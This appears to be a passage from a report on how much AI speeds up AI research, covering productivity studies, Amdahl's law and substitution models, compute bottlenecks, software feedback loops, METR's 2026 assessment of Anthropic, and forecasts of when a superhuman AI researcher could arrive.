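METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. When METR compared the model's time estimates with people's on 34 examples, the model's were usually longer. Staff who estimated their own savings also gave lower figures than those from the transcripts. The bigger problem is that people wouldn't have done some of this work without AI. For one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated manual hours in the sample that METR checked. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its estimates of the effort behind changes to OpenAI's Codex software, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

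### From some tasks to the whole job

Suppose AI makes an engineer $g$ times as fast at work that used to fill a share $s$ of the day, and does nothing for the rest. METR (2026) distinguishes three ways to state the gain. Uplift on old tasks asks how much faster the engineer could get through the old day's work. Uplift on new tasks asks how long the new day's work would have taken without AI. Uplift in value asks how much more useful work gets done. If the engineer keeps dividing the day in the same proportions, the first two are

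$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g} \qquad U_{\text{new}} = (1-s) + s\,g$$

For someone who spends time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. Under one common assumption, both kinds of work are necessary but more of one can partly make up for less of the other, and $U_{\text{value}} = g^s$.

| Share of the day that AI speeds up | Saving on that work | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
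|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% (5 times as fast) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 95% (20 times as fast) | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 50% (2 times as fast) | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 75% (4 times as fast) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In the top row, a saving of 80% on the selected work shortens the old day by only 8%. An Anthropic study of conversations with Claude used similar figures, an 80% saving on about 11% of the economy's work, and estimated a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR suspects even this is too high. People bring Claude the tasks it does well, such as translating a paragraph, and the 80% may not apply to everything else a translator does. If it applied to only a quarter of that 11%, the saving on old work would be about 2%.

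The opposite error is also possible, because a study of old tasks can miss the most valuable thing AI does. Suppose AI doesn't help with an engineer's ordinary work but lets the engineer build a testing tool in four hours instead of the 40 it would take without AI. The engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on the tool. The table shows the gain for that day if the tool is worth 2, 6 or 20 hours of ordinary work.

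| Worth of the tool, in hours of ordinary work | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 |

A trial like METR's, which fixes its task list in advance, would probably find no gain in any of these cases. A transcript study covers only the work done with AI, so it would find a tenfold saving in all of them, from 40 hours to four. METR calls something like the two-hour tool a "Cadillac task", meaning a luxury that people choose only because AI has made it quick. The 20-hour tool wasn't worth building before, but now it triples the value of the day. Only someone who knows what a tool did for the project can tell which kind it is.

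Kwa (2026) tries to avoid this problem by starting from output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. The formula for value then gives a labor uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

That figure barely changes when Kwa varies how well extra code can substitute for other work, because how people choose to spend their time already reflects this. If more code were nearly useless, researchers would spend less time on it, and output would rise eightfold only if AI made coding enormously faster. The share of time spent coding matters much more, with the uplift falling to 1.9 at 30% and rising to 4.3 at 70%.

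The larger doubt is whether a line of code still represents as much progress on a task as it did before AI. Developers in METR's first trial may have written about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimates to around 2. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, although some may be generating code because it's fun. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and mentions that others at METR disagree.

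### Choosing a number for a forecast

The studies are easier to compare when their results are all expressed as labor uplift, where 1 means no change. For the trials, uplift is the time taken without AI divided by the time taken with it.

| Evidence | Date of the tools | Labor uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) | Too low for less familiar projects |
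| METR's second trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) | Probably too low |
| METR's second trial, new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | Probably too low |
| Transcripts of seven METR staff | January 2026 | 1.5 to 13, on assisted work only | Too high for the whole job |
| METR's survey, value | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 | Probably too high |
| Anthropic staff survey | March 2026 | 4 | Probably too high |
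| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | Spring 2026 | About 2.5 | Too high if AI code is wordy or barely useful |

The low estimates all come from trials of 2025 tools, and the high ones from other methods applied to 2026 tools, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better AI and how much from the change of method. The trend within METR's trials is no more reliable. The returning developers went from slower to faster with AI in well under a year, but the two intervals are so wide that the improvement could be anything from nothing to more than a doubling.

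For researchers at a leading AI company in the spring of 2026, a range of about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable for labor uplift, as distinct from acceleration. This range relies on Kwa's estimate and on discounted surveys, and someone who distrusts both could defend a lower figure.

Low labor uplift is weaker evidence against early automation than it seems. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to do a task by hand, but with an agent needs ten minutes to describe it and 80 minutes to check the result. The uplift is about 1.3. If the agent's error rate then falls far enough for the engineer to skip the checking, the same task takes ten minutes of human time and the uplift is 12. The agent may have improved gradually, yet a productivity study done the month before would have shown little sign of the jump. A forecaster would learn more from how checking time changes between models than from the total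 time.

Trials could measure that without asking anyone to give up AI, by giving some people an older model and others a newer one, as METR did in its pilot with the fine-tuning script. A series of such comparisons would show how quickly uplift is growing, even after people no longer remember how long the work took without AI. But no study of assisted work can show when SAR will arrive, because all such studies measure how long a person takes.

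## Turning gains on tasks into a faster pace of research

Labor uplift doesn't translate directly into acceleration, because some of the extra work may have to wait for decisions or chips. To estimate acceleration from labor uplift, a forecaster needs a rule for combining the inputs that AI speeds up with those it doesn't.

### Speeding up part of the work

The simplest rule is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a share $s$ of that time goes to work that AI makes $g$ times as fast. That work now takes $s/g$, while the rest still takes $1-s$. The speedup is the old time divided by the new time, which gives the same formula as uplift on old tasks:

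$$S = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

If half the work becomes ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its old time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

Using AI to speed up more of the work often helps more than speeding up the same part further. If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. Making that 80% a hundred times faster raises the overall speedup to 4.8 times, but extending the tenfold speedup to 95% of the work raises it to 6.9 times.

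Amdahl's law assumes that people can move to the slow work, so actual gains can be smaller than it predicts. Suppose a team has five researchers who write code and five who analyze results, and coding becomes ten times faster. If the coders can't analyze results, the team finishes no more projects than before. If anyone can do either job, one person can write all the code while nine analyze results, and output rises to 1.8 times its previous level. A real company is probably between these two cases, since a good engineer may be a poor judge of experiments.

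### Replacing scarce work with cheap work

Amdahl's law also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, a team with plenty of code can try ten rough versions of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which one is best. Economists describe this kind of trade with a constant-elasticity production function:

$$Y = \big[\beta\, q_1^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\, q_2^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

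Here $Y$ is research output, $q_1$ is the amount of code and $q_2$ is the amount of other work, all as multiples of their old levels. $\beta$ is the share of time that went to coding before AI. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of the other. When $\sigma$ is 0, no amount of extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When it is 1, the function becomes $q_1^{\beta} q_2^{1-\beta}$, and when it is above 1, a team can largely replace one kind of work with the other.

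If AI makes coding $g$ times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, the formula Kwa uses for the gain in output is

$$U = \big[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\big]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

When $\sigma$ is zero, this is Amdahl's law. The table uses the earlier example, in which coding takes half the time and then becomes ten times faster.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Gain in output | Gain if coding took no time at all | Share of time spent coding afterwards |
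|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit | 91% |

The same tenfold speedup can therefore produce a gain of 1.8 to 5.5. The last column could help narrow this range, because we would expect researchers to move away from coding if extra code is of little use without other work, and toward it if code can replace that work.

Kwa applies this idea to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day. If the elasticity $\sigma$ were zero and coding had taken half their time, instant coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, because every project would still need its usual share of other work. With an elasticity of 0.3, coding would have had to become about 114 times faster to produce the eightfold increase, and contributors would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa considers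 that implausible and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same function, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. In that case, an elasticity of around 0.4 would be consistent with Kwa's argument. Amdahl's law still looks too pessimistic for this kind of work, unless much of the new code is useless.

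Better models can speed up the tasks that agents already handle, and they can also take over tasks that only people could do before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates efficiency gains, which let a company get more AI research from the same chips, from capability gains, which shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. By the formula above, a human-only share of 50% limits the total gain to a factor of 2 at an elasticity of zero and a factor of 4 at 0.5. Cutting that share to 25% raises the limits to 4 and 16, whereas running more copies of the same agent leaves them unchanged.

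### Compute as a limit

A researcher who no longer needs to write code can analyze results instead, but can't become a graphics chip. Compute therefore needs its own place in the production function:

$$Y = \big[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $K$ is compute for research, $L$ is labor, and $Y$ is the pace of software progress, which includes better algorithms, training methods and data. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a useful definition of $L$. A value of 4 means the company does as well with AI as it would without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.

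When $\rho$ is negative and compute stays fixed, the pace cannot exceed $\alpha^{1/\rho}$ times its old level, however much labor the company adds. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this formula to examine the objection that limited compute will stop AI from rapidly improving itself. The last column below follows Forethought's calculation, which sets $\alpha$ to 0.5. The other columns apply the same formula to smaller increases in labor.

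| Elasticity between labor and compute | Pace with 3 times the labor | With 10 times | With 1,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

With three times the labor, the pace is between 1.5 and 1.7 in every row. We can therefore learn very little from today's teams' productivity data about whether the maximum is 6, 32 or unlimited. The rows differ much only when a company has far more AI labor than it has now.

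The intuitive case for a low limit is that machine learning is an experimental science. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they train a model with it, and they need more experiments as the easy ideas run out. Some algorithmic gains also appear only in large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that methods for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improve about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If companies stopped increasing training compute, better algorithms might help much less.

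The second row of the table comes from an estimate for American manufacturing, which Epoch AI used to argue that progress on fixed hardware would soon stall. Forethought gives several reasons to expect AI research to be more flexible than manufacturing. Studies of factories usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, so a thousandfold increase in labor is far outside the range they cover. Long-run estimates of the elasticity also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize. Fast AI workers could reorganize in days or weeks.

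Those studies also cover only the effect of having more workers, but AI could supply better ones. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast, though this is only a guess by eight people.

Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. This would help less if the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which need more compute as the models grow. Forethought answers that the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This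 is a fairly strong answer. Research staffs also grew quickly in those years, and the extra people may have made up for the shortage, but that would itself show that labor can partly replace large experiments. Forethought gives even more weight to the possibility that AI can improve in several ways, such as through better-designed experiments or better tools around a model, since limited compute would have to hold back all of them to stop progress.

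The maximum also depends on $\alpha$, which measures how much compute matters at the starting point. At an elasticity of 0.71, the maximum is 20 if $\alpha$ is 0.3 and only 2.4 if $\alpha$ is 0.7. Companies have been adding chips faster than people, so labor may now be the scarcer input, which would make the higher maximum more plausible.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor directly. They used data from four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of chip time. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which would make compute easy to replace with labor, but about zero when they counted the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which would make it impossible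 to replace.

These estimates shouldn't change a forecast much. They use only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

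Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute probably wouldn't stop rapid progress early on but could later. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. A forecaster can reasonably consider a maximum of 2 too low for AI research without assuming there is no maximum.

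### When improvements feed on themselves

The calculations so far treat the amount of AI labor as given. In a feedback loop, progress in AI increases that labor, which produces more progress. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a company where AI has replaced all human researchers and the number of chips stays fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.5 times as fast, because some work is duplicated, and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 1.3 times as hard. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 6 × 1.3 / 1.5, or 5.2 months, and the tenth takes 1.7 months. If each doubling instead makes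 the next one 1.6 times as hard, the second takes 6.4 months and the tenth takes 10.7 months.

Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown to find out which case is closer to the truth. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, which is probably faster than the required research effort has grown. If so, progress would keep speeding up once AI could do all the research. Forethought names two obstacles: fixed compute limits the number of experiments, and each new model takes months to train. Better algorithms could shorten both the experiments and the training, though not necessarily fast enough.

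A hard compute limit would change this result. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity between labor and compute is below 1, extra AI researchers can't produce explosive growth on fixed hardware unless each improvement in algorithms makes the next one easier to find. If that were true, a constant number of human researchers could have produced explosive growth without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

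Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that also applies while people still do part of the work. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep going without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. It requires that

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- $g_A/g_R$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It measures the return on research.
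- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort rises when models become more capable.
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much more capable models become when algorithms improve.

The product measures how much further improvement an initial one produces after one pass through the loop. If it is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to enough extra research to improve them by more than another 1%, and the growth rate rises.

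Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first term 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the third term is about 6.5 based on scaling data. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Over roughly the period between the two models, AI went from adding almost nothing to productivity at Anthropic to quadrupling it, if staff surveys are right. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, less than the 15% the condition requires. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen roughly tenfold.

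Even 9% is probably too high, because the survey was about labor, and research effort also includes compute. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the speed of research and development is proportional to labor$^{0.55}$ × compute$^{0.45}$. By that estimate, a fourfold labor uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per ECI point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If so, the first term is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, between the 5% and 9% estimates. The average could also understate the recent rate. If productivity rose 1.5-fold over the first ten ECI points and reached fourfold over the last six, the recent rate would be about 18% per point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough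 but seems to be getting stronger, and the evidence that it is getting stronger is better than the evidence that it isn't yet strong enough.

The model also implies that a one-time gain in labor speeds up research only temporarily. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company whose labor uplift rises to 3 and stays there will speed up for a while and then slow toward its old pace. With the paper's numbers, research effort has to triple every year to keep algorithms improving threefold a year. For algorithms to keep improving ninefold a year, which is twice that pace on a logarithmic scale, effort would have to grow ninefold a year. A forecaster therefore needs to know how fast labor uplift is rising as well as its current level.

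Progress might also come in spurts. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. If AI improves only one of two processes that a training run needs, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost, as in Amdahl's law. In a note published by METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, call their calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

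### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Because the theory allows such different outcomes, a direct measurement of progress inside an AI company is especially valuable. METR made the first detailed one at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

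METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores may be the better guide. Overall, METR judges that progress is about twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

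METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and its redactions cover most of METR's key evidence. Anthropic said they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. It took no payment, although *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan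 and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies give METR access and free tokens for its work.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's, but the company described them differently in public. Its August risk report said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a 2x speedup and said a higher figure was plausible. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

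If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast without the other factors. This is fairly good evidence against a hard bottleneck so far. Coding agents would have added very little to the pace if Anthropic's research had been as constrained as that of the hypothetical team that went from five experiments a week to six.

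The result also makes the lowest elasticity in the compute table look unlikely. At 0.5, AI would need to provide a labor uplift of nearly 6 to make progress 1.7 times as fast, well above most estimates for Anthropic. But a maximum of 6 or 32 would hardly affect progress at this stage, so METR's finding doesn't rule out either. METR also found no obstacle for the next year, but that isn't strong evidence about a company with a thousand times as much AI labor.

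The finding does not show whether the acceleration extends to judgment tasks, because METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks. The acceleration might be much smaller on work that nobody can score quickly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this could happen even with a strong feedback loop, because the loop needs only the narrow skills that improve algorithms. Progress on those skills could accelerate while broader abilities, including research taste, improve at their old rate or become a bottleneck later.

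People at Anthropic were also still making the important judgments during the period METR studied. If those judgments took 20% of researchers' time before AI, and AI doesn't help with them, Amdahl's law would limit labor uplift to a factor of 5. Anthropic could have reached its current pace without getting close to that limit, so the measured acceleration doesn't show that AI has learned to make those judgments or that progress can continue without them.

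### From acceleration back to labor uplift

Making research 1.7 times as fast requires a labor uplift much larger than 1.7, partly because the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow when researchers work faster. With Greenblatt's exponents, the required uplift is $1.7^{1/0.55}$, or about 2.6. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas figure of 2.83 for labor uplift at Anthropic implies that research and development there was about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

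This calculation may still understate the uplift, because models also improve when companies train them with more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four- to fivefold a year in training compute and about threefold in algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, with 4.5-fold growth in compute, algorithms then account for about 42% of the old pace:

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 4.5} \approx 0.42$$

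If AI speeds up only that 42% while training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress must become about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to become 1.7 times as fast. The labor uplift would then be about 6. The table shows the same calculation for three of METR's estimates, assuming AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration due to AI | Labor uplift if research produces all progress | Labor uplift if research produces 42% of it |
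|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, all developers | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9, Anthropic only | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 2.8, top of the interval | 2.4 | 5 | 14 |

The productivity studies suggested a labor uplift of roughly 1.5 to 3 at leading companies in the spring of 2026. That range fits both figures in the first row and the lower one in the second, but it is hard to reconcile with the second row's uplift of 6. Uplift may have grown between the spring and October, or the AECI result may overstate the acceleration. The last column could also assume too little algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, they account for about 60% of the old pace, and the uplift in the second row falls from 6 to about 4.

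The same steps can turn a forecast of labor uplift into a forecast of acceleration. An uplift of 3 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms account for 42% of overall progress, that uplift makes overall progress about 1.35 times as fast. An uplift of 10 makes it about 2.1 times as fast, close to Cotra's estimate that doubling the pace would take a tenfold uplift. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March would make overall progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

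## Building the forecast

Acceleration describes how fast AI is improving at one moment. To put a date on SAR, a forecaster must also estimate how far agents still have to go in each kind of work and how quickly they are improving at it. Forecasters have made these estimates in quite different ways, which explains much of why their published dates differ.

### AI 2027: a benchmark and a list of gaps

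Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described in *AI 2027* a world in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians fall after the most likely year because a forecast like this has a long tail of late dates.

The supporting calculations come from *Timelines Forecast*, by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) with three forecasters from a group called FutureSearch. It forecasts the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that a company could use to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with 5% of its compute and with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run.

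Jurkovic and Lifland's first method extends METR's trend. In March 2025, the longest 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they assumed that it would double about every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of 1.5 months of work, and Lifland thought ten years. Lifland's figure already allows for uneven performance, since it requires ten years on an extended version of METR's suite where six months would be enough on real work timed by the best people. That 20-fold allowance is close to the 18- to 33-fold gap that later appeared in OpenAI's data.

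Lifland and Jurkovic also gave a probability of 40% to 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The dates below come from applying these assumptions to the March 2025 horizon. They don't account for the time needed to make agents faster and cheaper, or for any help from AI in its own development.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
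|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years of work | April 2031 | April 2028 |

In the last column, an 80-fold difference in the required horizon moves the date by only eight months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. The date therefore depends more on the guess about shrinking doublings than on the guess about what horizon a superhuman coder needs.

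The second method starts from RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic expected agents to match the best humans on it in about 2026 and then added time for what the benchmark leaves out. The table gives their median estimates in months, at the pace of progress in 2024.

| What agents must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding projects of about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
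| Changes to codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Superhuman speed at low cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything missing from the list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The simulation then shortened these times to reflect the help AI would give along the way. The median dates were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

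Most of the numbers are guesses, but Jurkovic had some data for the third row. METR had split its tasks into messier and less messy ones. On messier tasks longer than an hour, the best models of early 2025 did about as well as models from seven months earlier did on the less messy ones. For messier tasks under an hour, the lag was 15 months. This is a good way to measure a delay because it requires only old scores on the easier work, not a time horizon.

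A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so they discover new gaps once agents have crossed the old ones. The reply was that earlier benchmarks were much more obviously far from real work. Still, the row for anything missing has the least evidence, and it accounts for about a fifth of FutureSearch's total. The second row looks better in hindsight, since agents ported Bun's 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. But they had a working program to copy, and the milestone also calls for a wide variety of projects.

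Some of the early dates came from a coding error that made the median about nine months too early. When AI was halfway to a superhuman coder, the code made research 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87. Other corrections in May 2025 had already moved Lifland's medians for the two methods to 2029 and 2030.

### Coding and taste as separate skills

The AI Futures Project replaced this approach in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the forecast into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder (AC), meaning AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second goes from AC to SAR, and the third covers what happens after people are no longer needed for AI research.

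The first stage still extends METR's trend, with adjustments for changes in compute, staff and AI's own contribution. The second stage depends mainly on research taste. Once agents write all the code, compute limits the number of experiments, so further gains have to come from choosing better ones. The forecasters assume that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one, and that AI's taste improves by two to three standard deviations a year, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between researchers.

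This improves on a single trend because the two skills can start at different levels and grow at different rates. It also moved the superhuman coder's arrival, with median settings, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five extra years came from expecting AI to help less before it could do all the coding. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, accounting for the compute that experiments need added about another, and updates to other parameters made up the rest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leaned toward earlier dates than Lifland, put the median for AC in 2030 and for SAR in 2031.

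Nobody knows what time horizon AC requires, so in August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One uses company revenue. The other uses coding uplift, meaning how much faster engineers code with AI, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. On those estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. Starting instead from an uplift of 1.2, near the result for returning developers in METR's second trial, moves the date to May 2029.

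All three methods gave similar dates for AC. That is mildly reassuring, but the same few people chose the parameters for all of them.

### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa, who wrote it in about 15 hours, left out time horizons because one uncertain assumption about them could move the AI Futures Model's date by two decades. Two equations do most of the work:

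$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(CS) - \ln E]\big)$$

Here $S$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is human labor, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so their effort on each remaining task rises as $f$ grows. $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ are the returns to labor and compute, and $\beta$ is how much harder improvements become over time. $CS$ is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra chips, and $E$ is the effective compute needed to automate half the tasks.

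The parameter $v$ reflects how uneven AI performance is. If tasks were all about equally hard for AI, $v$ would be large and automation would go from half to nearly all very quickly. If a few tasks were much harder than the rest, $v$ would be small. Kwa puts $1/v$ between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and about 240 million times as much effective compute.

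Kwa assumes that software improves fivefold and compute 2.6-fold a year at the start, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, meeting the two requirements would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. In the full simulation, automation speeds up research, and compute grows more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and $v$ and $\beta$ affect the date most.

Even 99% automation might not count as a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) if the remaining 1% includes setting research priorities, because a company would still need people for that work. Kwa deliberately made this cautious assumption and two others: no part of the work can substitute for another, and capabilities don't speed up on their own. Kwa nevertheless thinks any reasonable model will put SAR before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down, a view that predates METR's assessment of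 Anthropic.

### The revision of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast substantially five days after METR published that assessment. From METR's numbers, they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had produced a probability of under 4% for an acceleration that large by November 2026. In August, they had judged that the world was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but by the new measure it was five months ahead of that scenario.

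They now expect SAR to arrive in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts all assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
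| Extending the rise in uplift per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Sometime in 2027 |
| Extending the levels of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the labor uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

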